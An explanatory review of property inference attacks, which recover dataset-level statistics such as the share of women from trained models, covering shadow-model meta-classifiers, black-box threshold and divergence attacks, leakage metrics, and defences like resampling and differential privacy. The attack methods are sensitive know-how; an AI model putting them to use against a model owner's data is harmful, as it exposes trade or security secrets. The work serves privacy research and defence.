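# Removing statistical properties of training data from a model after training

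## Statistical properties of training data and how they are read from a model

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples, called the training set. A training algorithm adjusts the model's many numerical weights step by step until the model gives good answers on those examples, such as an income bracket for a census record or a patient's age for an X-ray of a hand. The developers can then publish or sell the model without sharing the training set. But the weights depend on the examples, so an outsider who studies the model can sometimes infer things about the data that the owner never meant to reveal.

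A dataset-level property is a statistic of the whole training set, or of the population it came from, such as the ratio of men to women. A property inference attack, which many papers call distribution inference, is an attempt to learn such a property from a trained model, called the target model. In *Lessons Learned*, Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues (2022) conjectured that changing a model after training might not be enough to protect such a property from every attacker. Judging that conjecture requires knowing how the attacks work and how researchers score them.

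### One record or the whole set

Most research on leaks from models concerns single records. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to learn whether a particular record was in the training set. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021) gives the example of a training set of diabetes patients, where learning that someone's record is in the set reveals their diagnosis. In attribute inference, the attacker uses what they already know about a person to infer a missing sensitive detail. *QuanText* (2026), a paper on sharing text data without revealing its proportions, treats attribute inference as a matter of "sample-level privacy", which it distinguishes from dataset-level privacy.

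If half of 15,000 training records are women's, deleting one woman's record lowers the share of women by about 0.003 percentage points. A defence that hides whether any one record was present, such as differential privacy, can therefore leave the share of women about as visible as before.

These attacks can reveal information that a model's owner would want to keep private. Ganju et al., who extended them to fully connected neural networks in 2018, studied a classifier that detects Bitcoin mining from a computer's performance counters. They could tell from the classifier whether its training logs came from machines patched against Meltdown and Spectre, two processor vulnerabilities. That information would be useful to anyone planning to break into the machines' network. Stock et al. imagine a dating app that trains a model to predict good matches, and a competitor that extracts the age distribution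 of the app's customers from the model and uses it to target advertising.

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference poses no significant privacy risk, since the attacker learns something general about the training set and nothing about a particular person. The paper makes an exception for federated learning, where many parties train one model together without pooling their data. If one of those parties is a smartphone holding its owner's health measurements, a statistic of the phone's data is a fact about the owner. The argument seems right about individuals, but it doesn't rule out the harm in either example above, where a network operator or a company could have a trade or security secret exposed.

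### The attack, step by step

The method of attack depends on the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker sees all the weights, while a black-box attacker can only send queries and read the answers, as a paying customer of an online prediction service would. Ateniese and colleagues introduced the standard white-box attack in 2015 for older kinds of model. Stock and colleagues describe it in four steps, illustrated here with their experiment on the Census dataset, which has some 48,000 records and is used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year.

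1. The attacker chooses two candidate properties. Here these were "as many women as men" and "two men for every woman".
2. For each candidate, the attacker builds an auxiliary dataset that has the property. Stock and colleagues picked 7,500 women and 7,500 men for one, and 5,000 women and 10,000 men for the other.
3. On each auxiliary dataset the attacker trains many shadow models, which have the same architecture and the same task as the target model. Stock and colleagues trained 2,000 per dataset. Each starts from different random weights, so no two come out alike.
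4. The attacker trains a meta-classifier, a second-level model that takes the weights of a shadow model as its input and predicts which auxiliary dataset that model came from. Given the weights of the target model, it returns a probability for each candidate property.

The method can be applied to more than two candidates. Berthold (2025), in *Property Inference Attacks with Fully-Connected Neural Networks*, divided the possible shares into as many as twenty classes. The attacker still needs data that resemble the owner's, knowledge of the model's architecture, and enough computing power to train hundreds or thousands of models.

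Step 4 is difficult because the same network can be written as many different lists of weights. In a fully connected network, every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. Swapping two neurons in the same hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the order of the weights but not the function the network computes. The Census models of Stock and colleagues had a hidden layer of 20 neurons, which allows 20!, or about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, orderings of the same model. Since each shadow model starts from random weights, a neuron that does a given job ends up in a different place each time. A meta-classifier that reads the weights as a plain list has to learn to ignore these differences in order before it can learn anything about women and men in the training data.

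Ganju (2018), in *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs*, compared several remedies: sorting the neurons into a standard order, treating the network as a graph, and treating each layer as a set. Sets worked best. The construction comes from an architecture known as Deep Sets, which relies on the fact that a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. For a set $X$ of neurons it computes

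$$\rho\Big(\sum_{x \in X} \varphi(x)\Big)$$

where $\varphi$ and $\rho$ are themselves small neural networks. As Berthold describes it, the meta-classifier has one $\varphi$ per layer of the target model. That $\varphi$ turns each neuron's weights and bias (plus, after the first layer, a summary of the layer before) into a short vector. The meta-classifier adds up the vectors within each layer, joins the layer sums together, and passes the result to $\rho$, which names the property. Shuffle the neurons and the output stays the same.

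### Two cheap tests that need only answers

Suri and Evans added two much simpler black-box attacks. Both need only the target model's output labels and some of the attacker's own labelled data.

In the loss test, the attacker assembles two test sets, one for each candidate property, and measures the target model's accuracy on both. The attacker guesses the property whose test set gives the higher accuracy, on the assumption that a model should do best on data like its training data. The attacker does not need to train any models. The test is unreliable if one test set is easier than the other, because every model will do better on the easier set, whatever its training data.

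The threshold test corrects for that. The attacker trains a small group of models for each candidate (Suri and Evans used 50), measures their accuracy on both test sets, and keeps the set that separates the groups more widely. A simple search then finds the accuracy cut-off that best divides the groups, and the attacker guesses based on whether the target model's accuracy falls above or below it. The meta-classifier in the same experiments needed 800 shadow models per candidate.

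### The distinguishing game and the advantage

Comparing such different attacks requires a common definition of success. Suri and Evans defined it through a game, a form they borrowed from cryptography. The model's trainer and the attacker both know a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of records and two functions, $\mathcal{G}_0$ and $\mathcal{G}_1$, that change it, for instance by resampling so that women make up half of the records under one function and a third under the other. The trainer flips a fair coin $b$, draws a training set from $\mathcal{G}_b(\mathcal{D})$, trains a model on it and gives the attacker access to the model. The attacker then makes a guess $\hat{b}$ of the value of $b$.

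The attacker knows both candidates in advance because they are the hypotheses the attacker has chosen to test. The candidates don't have to be ratios. In some of the experiments, the property was the average number of links per node in a graph.

The advantage measures how much more often the attacker names a property when it is true than when it is false:

$$\mathrm{Adv} = \big|\Pr[\hat{b}=1 \mid b=1] - \Pr[\hat{b}=1 \mid b=0]\big|$$

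An advantage of 0 means the attacker does no better than guessing, and an advantage of 1 means the attacker is always right. Because the coin is fair, an attacker who is right with probability $\omega$ (at least one half) has an advantage of $2\omega - 1$. Accuracy of 75% therefore means an advantage of 0.5, and 99.3% means 0.986. Each advantage describes a single attack algorithm, so a low advantage for one meta-classifier does not rule out a higher advantage for another, as Suri and Evans note about their own results.

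### Leakage counted in records

An attack's accuracy alone is a poor measure of how much information leaks from a model. A training set with 50% women is easy to tell from one with none but hard to tell from one with 52%, so the same accuracy implies very different amounts of leakage in the two cases. Suri and Evans therefore compare the attacker's accuracy with the accuracy someone could achieve without the model, given $n$ records drawn directly from the training distribution.

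Write $p$ for the smaller of the two candidate ratios and $q$ for the larger. Suri and Evans prove that with $n$ records nobody can be right more often than

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{1 - r^n}, \qquad r = \max\left(\frac{p}{q},\ \frac{1-q}{1-p}\right)$$

The closer the two ratios, the closer $r$ is to 1 and the more records it takes. Setting this ceiling equal to the accuracy $\omega$ that an attack reached, and solving for $n$, gives their measure:

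$$n_{\text{leaked}} = \frac{\log\big(4\omega(1-\omega)\big)}{\log r}$$

In the Census experiment of Stock and colleagues, a meta-classifier distinguished training data that was 50% women from training data that was 33% women with 99.3% accuracy. Here $r$ is the larger of (1/3)/(1/2) = 0.667 and (1/2)/(2/3) = 0.75, so $r$ = 0.75. The numerator is ln(4 × 0.993 × 0.007) = ln 0.0278 = −3.58, and the denominator is ln 0.75 = −0.288. Dividing the first by the second gives about 12 records.

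That figure is a lower bound because the formula inverts an upper limit on accuracy. Fewer than 12 records could never be enough, but 12 may not be enough either. Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, read it as the minimum number of records an attacker would need. The real requirement in this example is much higher, since a person who draws records at random and counts the women needs around 200 of them to be right 99.3% of the time. The gap is partly due to the proof, which replaces an average over records with its largest possible value. The measure is good for ranking attacks, but it understates the leak if taken literally as the number of records that have escaped.

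### How strong the early attacks were

A second reason for caution about the 99.3% is whose data the attacker uses. Ganju et al. reported 97% accuracy in distinguishing models trained on Census data with 38% women from those trained on data with 65% women. Suri and Evans reproduced that result, but accuracy fell to 62% when the attacker and the owner shared no records and both candidate training sets had the same size and the same balance of high and low earners. Evidently the meta-classifier's earlier accuracy came mostly from differences between the datasets other than the share of women.

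The results were similar for a model that detects botnets in network traffic. When the attacker and the model's trainer drew on the same pool of data, the attacker could almost always tell how tightly clustered the training graphs were, even with only ten shadow models. When their data was separate, the meta-classifier and the threshold test were barely more accurate than chance, and the loss test was 63% accurate.

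Stock and colleagues trained their target models in the same way as their shadow models and on the same auxiliary datasets, so their meta-classifier could have benefited from recognising the records themselves. This was defensible for their purpose, because they wanted a strong attack for a model's owner to train against, and the owner has the data. Their figure of 99.3% is probably too high as an estimate of what an outsider could achieve.

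Under the stricter rules, Suri and Evans found the following, taking the best of the loss test, the threshold test and the meta-classifier.

| Training data and task | Property | Smallest gap between ratios that gave 75% accuracy | Median $n_{\text{leaked}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, income | share of women | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Census, income | share of white people | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Celebrity photos, smiling | share of women | 0.5 | 0.3 |
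| Celebrity photos, gender | share of young people | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Hand X-rays, bone age | share of women | 0.2 | 6.2 |
| Citation graph, subject area | average links per paper | not a ratio | 30.6 |

On Census, the attacker needed a gap as wide as 20% versus 70% women to reach 75% accuracy. Most of these attacks revealed less than a single record would. On the bone-age models, a gap of 0.3 was enough for at least 90% accuracy, and accuracy was perfect in the best cases. Suri and Evans could not explain why this dataset leaked so much more than the others. The meta-classifier takes more computation than the threshold test, but the threshold test beat it in about 30% of the experiments.

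A real attacker would often have no two candidate ratios in mind, so Suri and Evans also trained meta-classifiers to estimate the ratio directly. On bone age the mean squared error was 0.001, which corresponds to a typical error of about three percentage points. For the share of women in Census it was 0.053, or about 23 points. For race in Census it was 0.091, close to the 0.1 that an attacker can expect by ignoring the model and always answering "one half". The corresponding $n_{\text{leaked}}$ for race is nevertheless 6 records, so the version of the measure for direct estimates is somewhat suspect when the estimates are bad.

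### What attackers have managed since

Suri and Evans warned that their small numbers did not show that every attacker would fail. Within about a year, Suri, Lu and colleagues, a group that included Evans, proved them right with a new black-box attack that uses no meta-classifier. The attacker trains shadow models for both candidates as before, then runs them and the target model on the same inputs. The attacker compares the predicted probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Each pair of shadow models, one from each candidate, counts as one vote for the candidate whose model's predictions are closer to the target's, and the majority decides. The attack is probably strong because of this pairing, which yields 2,500 comparisons from 50 models per candidate.

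On a newer version of the Census data, with 50% women against 20%, the threshold test scored 50.0%, the white-box meta-classifier 78.6% and the new attack 89.8%. On bone age the new attack reached 99.9%. The most instructive case is a set of Texas hospital records, where the task was to predict the surgical procedure. All three earlier attacks, the white-box one included, were stuck at 50.0% for the share of women, and anyone relying on them would have declared the model safe. The new attack scored 89.3%. (The paper's own discussion still describes the Texas data as leaking next to nothing, which fits the older attacks and not the figures for the new one.)

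It is surprising for a black-box attack to beat a white-box one, since anyone who holds the weights can also run the model and look at its outputs. The result reflects the limits of the meta-classifiers of the time, which had to find a faint pattern among a great many weights. The white-box attack did better on models that judge whether a celebrity's mouth is open, where the property to be inferred was the share of people with wavy hair. Wavy hair is almost uncorrelated with that task, and the attack on the outputs got 56.8%, barely above chance, while the meta-classifier that read the weights got 92.0%. A property can therefore be nearly undetectable in a model's outputs but still be detectable in its weights.

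Suri and colleagues also tested attackers with fewer resources and less information. Averaged over a range of ratios, accuracy for the share of women in the newer Census data was 82.5% with 50 shadow models per candidate and 73.0% with five. When the target model returned only labels without probabilities, accuracy was 77.3%. A wrong guess about the architecture reduced accuracy more, to 56.6% when the attacker used simple linear shadow models against a two-layer neural network.

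The accuracy of these attacks still varies. In *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025), a baseline black-box attack with 32 shadow models per ratio distinguished Census training data with 5% Black people from data with 15% with 86% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 51%, about chance, when distinguishing 30% women from 50%. Combining attacks can help. In *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025), Liu, Li and colleagues raised the accuracy of a black-box attack on an image classifier from 89% to 96% by adding adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to make a model err.

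In some attacks, the attacker can also influence training. Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, in *Property Inference from Poisoning*, consider an attacker who controls part of the training data and plants records there to increase the leak. *SNAP* uses the same kind of poisoning because earlier attacks required a large number of shadow models. "Property existence attacks" test only whether a group appears in the data at all. Abascal, Berrios and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning*, treat them as the special case in which one of the candidate ratios is zero. Suri and Evans had already found that this case can be much easier. On Census, they could tell a training set without any women from almost any other with close to 100% accuracy.

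An attacker can infer these properties more directly from a model that generates data, by producing a large sample and measuring it. *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs* introduced this approach with generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator. *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) applies it to models that generate graphs. The attacker generates synthetic graphs and calculates their density or average number of links, without using shadow models. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) applies both sampling and shadow models to language models.

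## Why training leaves these properties in a model, and what retraining differently achieves

A model that predicts income has to learn how schooling, occupation and working hours affect pay. It has no obvious need to learn the share of women in its training data, yet attackers can often recover that share from the model. Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues (2022), in *Distribution inference risks*, traced this leak to three sources: the two datasets the attacker is trying to tell apart may imply different correct answers, the form of the model may not fit the data, and the data are always finite. Each source can cause a leak even in linear regression, one of the simplest models, so a defence meant to hold in the worst case has to address all three.

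Linear regression assumes that a label $Y$ depends on a feature $X$ as

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Training means choosing the intercept and slope that minimise the squared error on $n$ records. These two numbers are the model's weights, and they vary from one training set to the next because each training set is a random sample. If they vary around different values under the two candidates, or by different amounts, an attacker can beat chance by guessing the candidate that makes the observed weights more likely.

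### Different correct answers

Suppose a shop trains a model to predict who will buy a surfboard. A date in June raises the chance of a sale in the northern hemisphere and lowers it in the southern hemisphere, so a competitor who sees the model's weight on June can infer which hemisphere the customers live in.

The average label among records with features $x$, written $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, is the best answer a model can give for them. If the true coefficients differ between the two candidates, $\beta^0$ under one and $\beta^1$ under the other, the fitted coefficients centre on $\beta^0$ in the first case and $\beta^1$ in the second, because least squares is right on average. More data moves the fitted coefficients closer to the true ones, which makes the attack easier.

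The share of women can leak in this way when sex is not one of the model's inputs. Suppose that in some occupation 30% of men and 10% of women earn more than $50,000. A model with sex as an input should predict 30% for a man and 10% for a woman, however many women the dataset contains. Without that input, it has to make the same prediction for both. If the occupation has the same proportion of women as the dataset, that prediction is 20% when half the people are women and 23.3% when there are two men for every woman.

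Hartmann and colleagues prove the general version for datasets that differ only through resampling. The correct answers stay the same if the property concerns an input, but can change if it does not. Deleting a sensitive column can therefore create a leak. Suri and Evans reject column deletion for a related reason: the remaining columns correlate with the deleted one.

### A model of the wrong form

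Now let the correct answers be the same under both candidates. The truth is $Y = X + 1 + \varepsilon$ in each case, and only the spread of $X$ differs. The owner fits a line without an intercept, $Y = \beta_1 X + \varepsilon$, which cannot represent the truth. As the number of records grows, the least-squares slope tends to

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[XY]}{\mathbb{E}[X^2]} = 1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[X]}{\mathbb{E}[X^2]}$$

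If $X$ is uniform between 0 and 1, its mean is 1/2 and its mean square is 1/3, so the slope tends to 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. If $X$ is uniform between 0 and 2, its mean is 1 and its mean square is 4/3, so the slope tends to 1.75. The slope is steeper than it would be with an intercept because the line has to pass through the origin, and how much steeper depends on where the data lie. An attacker who sees a slope near 2.5 knows that the values of $X$ were small.

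Stretching $X$ by a factor $c$ multiplies the extra term by $1/c$. Hartmann and colleagues give the multiplier as $c$, which would make the slope rise to 4 in this example. Their conclusion that the slopes differ still holds, except in a case they overlook. If $X$ averages zero, the extra term vanishes and both slopes tend to 1. Adding the intercept stops this leak, since both slopes then tend to 1, but collecting more data does not.

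### Too few records

Suppose the owner has added the intercept, so that the model has the right form and the slope is right on average. It still varies around the true value, with a variance of about

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat\beta_1] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,s^2}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of $X$ in the training set. Take 100 records and noise with $\sigma = 1$. When $X$ runs from 0 to 1, the fitted slope has a standard deviation of 0.35. When $X$ runs from 0 to 2, the standard deviation is 0.17. A fitted slope far from the truth therefore points to the narrower data.

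Hartmann and colleagues note that both variances shrink to zero as $n$ grows, and they recommend more data as a defence. More data protects against most attackers, because they have only an estimate of the true slope and cannot use the difference in spread once the owner's model is more precise than that estimate. But the first standard deviation stays twice as large as the second, whatever the number of records. An attacker who knew the true slope exactly and could read the fitted one to full precision would therefore guess right about 66% of the time, with 100 records or 100 million.

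### When a better model leaks more

To see whether real attacks exploit these sources in neural networks, Hartmann and colleagues used synthetic data, which let them study one source at a time. A small random network produced the labels from four features, and the target models had the same architecture. The researchers attacked these models with one white-box and one black-box meta-classifier.

To make the correct answers differ between the candidates, they created the second candidate by perturbing the weights of the labelling network. Larger perturbations made the attacks more accurate. They then stopped training early at various points and found that target models leaked more when they fitted their data better.

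The result reversed when both candidates had the same labelling network and differed only in the average of the features. The models with the worse fit then leaked more, at least when the attacker had to estimate the average on a continuous scale. When the attacker only had to tell two extreme values apart, nearly every guess was right. Stopping training early was meant to imitate a model of the wrong form, but the imitation is imperfect because a half-trained network could still have learned the right function. In the test of finite data, the attackers' estimates got worse when the number of training records increased from 512 to 2,048.

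Hartmann and colleagues call it a "no-free-lunch situation" when the correct answers depend on the property. A perfect model then leaks the most, because it gives those answers, and no method can hide the property completely while keeping the model fully accurate. When the model has the wrong form, correcting the form both improves the predictions and reduces the leak. The order of repairs matters because collecting more data while the correct answers still depend on the property makes the leak worse.

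Results on real data fit this picture fairly well. Across their defence experiments, Suri and colleagues found a correlation above 0.55 between a model's accuracy at its task and the amount of information it leaked, measured as an equivalent number of records. Most models leaked heavily after one pass through the training data, well before they were good at their task, so stopping early is no defence. Leakage fell once training went on long enough for models to begin overfitting, but overfitting makes it easier to tell whether a particular person's record was in the data.

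The same experiments probably also include a case where the model has the wrong form for the data. On the newer Census data, the attack was right 100% of the time against linear models when it used linear shadow models, and 82.5% of the time against two-layer networks when it used two-layer shadow networks. A linear model is less able to fit the data, and its errors depend on who is in the data.

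### Causal learning

One response to the no-free-lunch problem is to restrict which features the model may use. If some features relate to the label in the same way under both candidates, the correct answers for a model that uses only those features are the same in both cases. Hartmann and colleagues argue that causes are the natural choice, because causal relations should hold everywhere, while other correlations appear in some settings and not in others. In a standard example, a classifier tells cows from camels by the grass or sand behind them, which correlates with the type of animal but doesn't determine it.

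Invariant risk minimisation is a training method that tries to find such stable relations. It needs data from several environments $e$, such as different regions or different contributors. One part of the model, $\Phi$, turns the features into a representation, and a second part, $w$, predicts the label from it. With $R^e$ for the average error in environment $e$, training solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R^e(w' \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

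The constraint requires the same $w$ to be the best predictor in every environment. A representation that included the background would violate this constraint in any environment where camels stand on grass.

Hartmann and colleagues tested this on a slightly different secret, whether a certain party had contributed to the training data. Four parties each held 512 records with two features. The first feature caused the label. The second was an effect of the label, and its noise increased from party to party, so leaving out the fourth party made the second feature a better predictor. An ordinary model uses both features, and its weights shift when the fourth party is left out.

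The attacks did much worse against an ideal model that was given only the cause. A model trained with invariant risk minimisation had to learn which feature was the cause, yet it resisted the white-box attack almost as well as the ideal model did. It came less close to the ideal model against the black-box attack. This model was less accurate on data like the training data but more accurate on data where the second feature's correlation with the label was reversed.

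Even the ideal model leaked a little. The dataset with all four parties had 2,048 records and the one without the fourth had 1,536, so the attacks could exploit the difference in precision. Hartmann and colleagues also acknowledge that their theoretical argument covers only the function the model computes, and that adding or removing a party might still change how the weights compute it. The evidence comes from a toy problem with two features, so it supports the idea more than it supports any method an owner could use today.

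### Resampling to a public ratio

An owner who knows which ratio to hide can change it before training. *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs* proposed, but did not test, adding or removing records until the ratio reaches a fixed value such as one half, whatever it was before. An owner with 7,000 women and 3,000 men would drop 4,000 women and train on the remaining 6,000 people.

Suri and colleagues tested the idea with their attack that compares output probabilities. The table gives their results for the share of women in the newer Census data, along with results for several defences that add noise. Attack accuracy is an average over many candidate ratios. The last column is for an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and applies it to the shadow models too.

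| Defence | Task accuracy | Attack accuracy | Attack accuracy, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 82.5% | – |
| Removing records to reach one half | 77.5% | 56.7% | 80.4% |
| Duplicating records to reach one half | 77.3% | 51.9% | – |
| Differential privacy, $\epsilon = 1$ | 77.0% | 69.3% | 86.4% |
| Differential privacy, $\epsilon = 0.12$ | 75.6% | 73.4% | 91.5% |
| Flipping 20% of the labels | 77.3% | 78.9% | – |
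| Flipping 40% of the labels | 74.9% | 70.0% | – |

Against an attacker who doesn't expect it, resampling is clearly the best of these methods. It lowers task accuracy by less than one point and brings the attack's accuracy close to chance. Removing records worked similarly on celebrity photos, where attack accuracy fell from 85.3% to 53.7%. On hand X-rays, where the secret was the share of older patients, it fell from 99.8% to 59.1%. However, resampling can make a model less fair. On the X-rays, it raised the model's precision for some groups and lowered it for others, by as much as 20%.

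The results in the adaptive column are much less encouraging. An attacker who copied the procedure recovered almost all of the lost accuracy on Census and reached 64.7% on the photos, but only 50.0% on the X-rays. Suri and colleagues' description of adaptive attacks as unlikely to be effective fits only the other one they tried, in which the attacker already knows some people in the original data. For example, if all 100 known men seem to be still in the training set but only 43 of 100 known women do, the owner must have removed some of the women, and the original share of women works out to 100/143, or 70%. This attack was right 57.1% of the time on Census and 65.9% on the X-rays, where the known records were a large part of the training set.

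The copying attack probably works because removing records hides the ratio but not the number of records left. An owner who wants equal numbers of women and men from a dataset of 10,000 people keeps everyone if half are women, but only 4,000 people if 20% are women. A model trained on 4,000 records is measurably less precise than one trained on 10,000.

Fixing the number of records in advance, as well as the ratio, would close this gap. Suppose the two candidate populations differ only in their share of women, and the owner always trains on 2,000 women and 2,000 men drawn at random. The training set then has the same distribution whichever population the data comes from, and so does everything computed from it. Every attacker's advantage is therefore zero, even with full access to the weights. An edit to a finished model has to match this result. The drawbacks are that the owner has to know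 which property to protect, give up data and accept that other properties stay exposed.

### Noise and preprocessing

Differential privacy adds noise during training, and a smaller $\epsilon$ means more noise. An attacker who trains shadow models with the same noise does better than against undefended models, although the result is mixed when measured in leaked records (2.9 and 4.8 for the two noise levels, against 4.2 without noise). Differential privacy seems to reduce the leak in the table because the owner's models were trained with noise and the attacker's were not. Owners who use differential privacy often publish their $\epsilon$, so an attacker could easily copy it.

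Adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand small changes to its inputs, was no better on the celebrity photos. Low-strength training raised attack accuracy from 85.3% to 86.8%, and medium-strength training raised it to 88.3%. High-strength training lowered it to 58.9% but also reduced the model's accuracy at its own task by 16 points.

Property unlearning, Stock and colleagues' method of editing finished models, failed to stop attackers it had not trained against. They then tried simpler changes to the training data. They averaged each result over 40 target models.

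| Data and property | Change to the training data | Attack accuracy | Task accuracy, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), darkened or not | none | 100% | – |
| | Gaussian noise | 51% | −1.3 |
| | random black and white pixels | 62% | −1.0 |
| Faces, with or without images labelled "Black" | none | 86.5% | – |
| | Gaussian noise | 52% | −13 |
| | random black and white pixels | 53% | −4.4 |
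| | mirroring the images | 76.5% | +3.1 |
| Census, share of women | none | 91.5% | – |
| | coarsening personal details | 63% | −1.4 to −3.5 |
| | blanking out the sex column | 63.5% | −1.4 to −3.5 |
| | artificial records | 61.5% | −1.4 to −3.5 |

The figures for digits look impressive, but nobody would need to hide whether the images had been darkened. The face models, which estimated age, were only 61% accurate to begin with, so a loss of 13 points is severe. Census is the most realistic of the three, and there the attacker still did clearly better than chance after each change. As we would expect from the argument about correct answers, blanking out the sex column failed to remove information about the share of women.

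Stock and colleagues consider artificial records the most promising option. They trained a generator on the real Census data and then trained the target models on its output, without any step to hide the share of women. A good generator reproduces that share, so the resulting models probably still have the property. The drop from 91.5% to 61.5% may again reflect a mismatch with shadow models trained on real records. None of these tests included an adaptive attacker. Stock and colleagues expect that one would weaken the defences, and experience with differential privacy suggests the same, so these results do not show that retraining on altered data is a generic defence either.

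*Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients in Machine Learning* (2024) gives a general reason why such defences fail. It studies attackers who see gradients, the weight updates that participants exchange when they train a model together. By Fano's inequality, every attacker must make errors if the gradients and the secret have low mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one tells about the other. But a change designed to fool one fixed classifier may not lower the mutual information, and probably raises it, because the change itself depends on the secret.

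### Defences that come with a bound

Two later defences start from a bound on how well any attacker can do. *Inf2Guard* (Noorbakhsh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes mutual information part of the training objective. It trains an encoder, a network that turns each record into a list of numbers, called a representation, that other models can use. Alongside the encoder, it trains one network to estimate the share of women in a group of records from their combined representations, and another to predict the labels. The encoder learns to make the first network less accurate and the second more accurate, and a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 fixes the balance.

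With $\lambda$ at 0.75, attack accuracy on Census fell from 68% to 34% (guessing among four ratios gives 25%), and task accuracy fell from 85% to 76%. Task accuracy fell less on hand X-rays, from 83% to 80%, while attack accuracy fell from 52% to 19% (chance is 14.3%). On celebrity photos, attack accuracy fell from 50% to 11%, close to chance (9.1%), and task accuracy fell by two percentage points. These are stronger tests than those of Stock and colleagues, because the attacker knew the defence's design and trained on the protected representations.

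However, the attacker in these experiments sees only the encoder's output, not its weights. And the secret is the ratio in a group of records passed through the encoder, not the ratio in the encoder's training data.

Noorbakhsh and colleagues also prove a bound for a property $u$ with two possible values. If $H$ is the uncertainty about $u$, in bits, that remains after seeing the representations, no attacker can be right more often than

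$$1 - \frac{H}{2\log_2(6/H)}$$

This bound applies to every attacker, but it is loose. Suppose the representations contain no information about a property that is equally likely to take either value. Then $H = 1$ and every attacker is right exactly half the time, but the formula only limits their accuracy to 81%. In practice the owner also has to estimate $H$ with a neural network, and the estimate may be inaccurate.

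*QuanText* protects text data that the owner wants to release, such as tweets or conversations between patients and doctors. The owner lists the relevant attributes, such as topic, stance and sentiment. The method uses similar public data to construct $\gamma$ candidate distributions for each attribute, given the attribute it depends on most. It finds the $k$ candidates closest to the private data, picks one at random, and has a language model rewrite every text to fit the chosen distribution. A positive tweet about climate change might become a negative one that reuses phrases such as "clean energy". The method changes correlated attributes along with the secret one because an attacker could otherwise infer the secret from them.

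If the language model follows its instructions perfectly and writing style is independent of content, seeing the release can multiply an attacker's chance of guessing the secret by at most

$$\left(\frac{\gamma}{k}\right)^{1+\sum_{i=2}^{m}\psi_{\pi(i)}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of attributes, and $\psi_{\pi(i)}$ is the number of values of the attribute on which attribute $i$ depends. With only one attribute, the exponent is 1, so the attacker's chance can at most double at the strongest setting in the experiments, $\gamma/k = 2$. This bound is useful if the attacker starts with thousands of possible values. If the attacker is choosing between two equally likely candidates, doubling the chance takes it from 1/2 to 1, so the bound rules nothing out. For the tweets, stance and sentiment each depend on the topic, which has five values, so the exponent is 11 and the factor is 2,048 even at the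 strongest setting.

The measured protection is more useful than the bound. As $\gamma/k$ fell from 12 to 2, the attacker's average error rose from about one percentage point to about ten, while a combined score for text quality fell from 0.85 to 0.77. With differentially private generators, the error stayed low at every noise level. However, the attack used a language model to label the released texts and then counted the labels. An attacker who knew the method would instead try to work out the private ratio from the released one.

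Changing the data before any training has one advantage over every other approach here, which is that any limit that holds for the released texts also holds for anything computed from them, including the weights of every model anyone later trains on them.

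## What counts as removal, and what the conjecture says

An owner who has lost the training data, or cannot afford to retrain, can only edit the finished model. Stock and colleagues doubt that such an edit can hide a dataset-level property. The weak form of their doubt is that post-training methods such as property unlearning "might not suffice to provide the desirable generic protection". The strong form is that completely pruning a property from a trained network is "not possible without greatly limiting its utility".

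The failure of one method supports the weak form, which concerns a family of methods. It is much weaker evidence for the strong form, which rules out every method, including those nobody has thought of yet. Stock and colleagues are slightly hesitant about the strong form. In their discussion, they call complete pruning "hard or even impossible", and in the version published in 2023 they call it "hard to impossible". They variously describe the damage to utility as great, significant and severe, but never give a number.

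By generic protection they mean protection against a whole class of attackers, including attackers the owner has not tested. They consider white-box attackers who also know the architecture, the learning rate and the number of training epochs. It is unclear how wide the class is. Some passages refer to all attackers targeting a given property, but the attackers in the unlearning experiments were all meta-classifiers of one design, trained on different shadow models.

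### Four standards of removal

Whether an edit has removed a property depends on who is checking and what access they have. The possible standards, roughly from weakest to strongest, are as follows.

1. One named attacker fails. The owner picks an attack and edits the model until that attack does no better than guessing. The standard concerns whatever access that attacker has. Property unlearning aims at this standard directly.
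2. The outputs show a chosen ratio. A language model trained on medical conversations might, for example, generate equal numbers of female and male patients, whatever the share in its training data. This concerns black-box access only.
3. Every attacker in a stated class fails. The definition of the class fixes the access: it might contain everyone who can send a thousand queries, or everyone who holds the weights.
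4. The released model is statistically indistinguishable from one trained on data with another property. This concerns full white-box access with unlimited computing power, and so covers every weaker attacker too.

The order is not strict at the bottom, because a model whose outputs show the chosen ratio can still fail against a named attacker who reads the weights, or even against other black-box attackers. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, steered language models to a chosen ratio of female patients, but on new prompts the frequency of the word "her" tracked the true ratio almost as closely as before.

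Huang and colleagues considered a stricter goal, that every attack they studied should return the same estimate as it would for a model trained at the chosen ratio. They set it aside because the owner would have to train that model to know what to match. They also remark that no single defence is likely to make all attacks return the chosen ratio itself. That would be the wrong requirement anyway, because attacks make errors. A model actually trained on 50% women would fail if any attack estimated the share at 46%.

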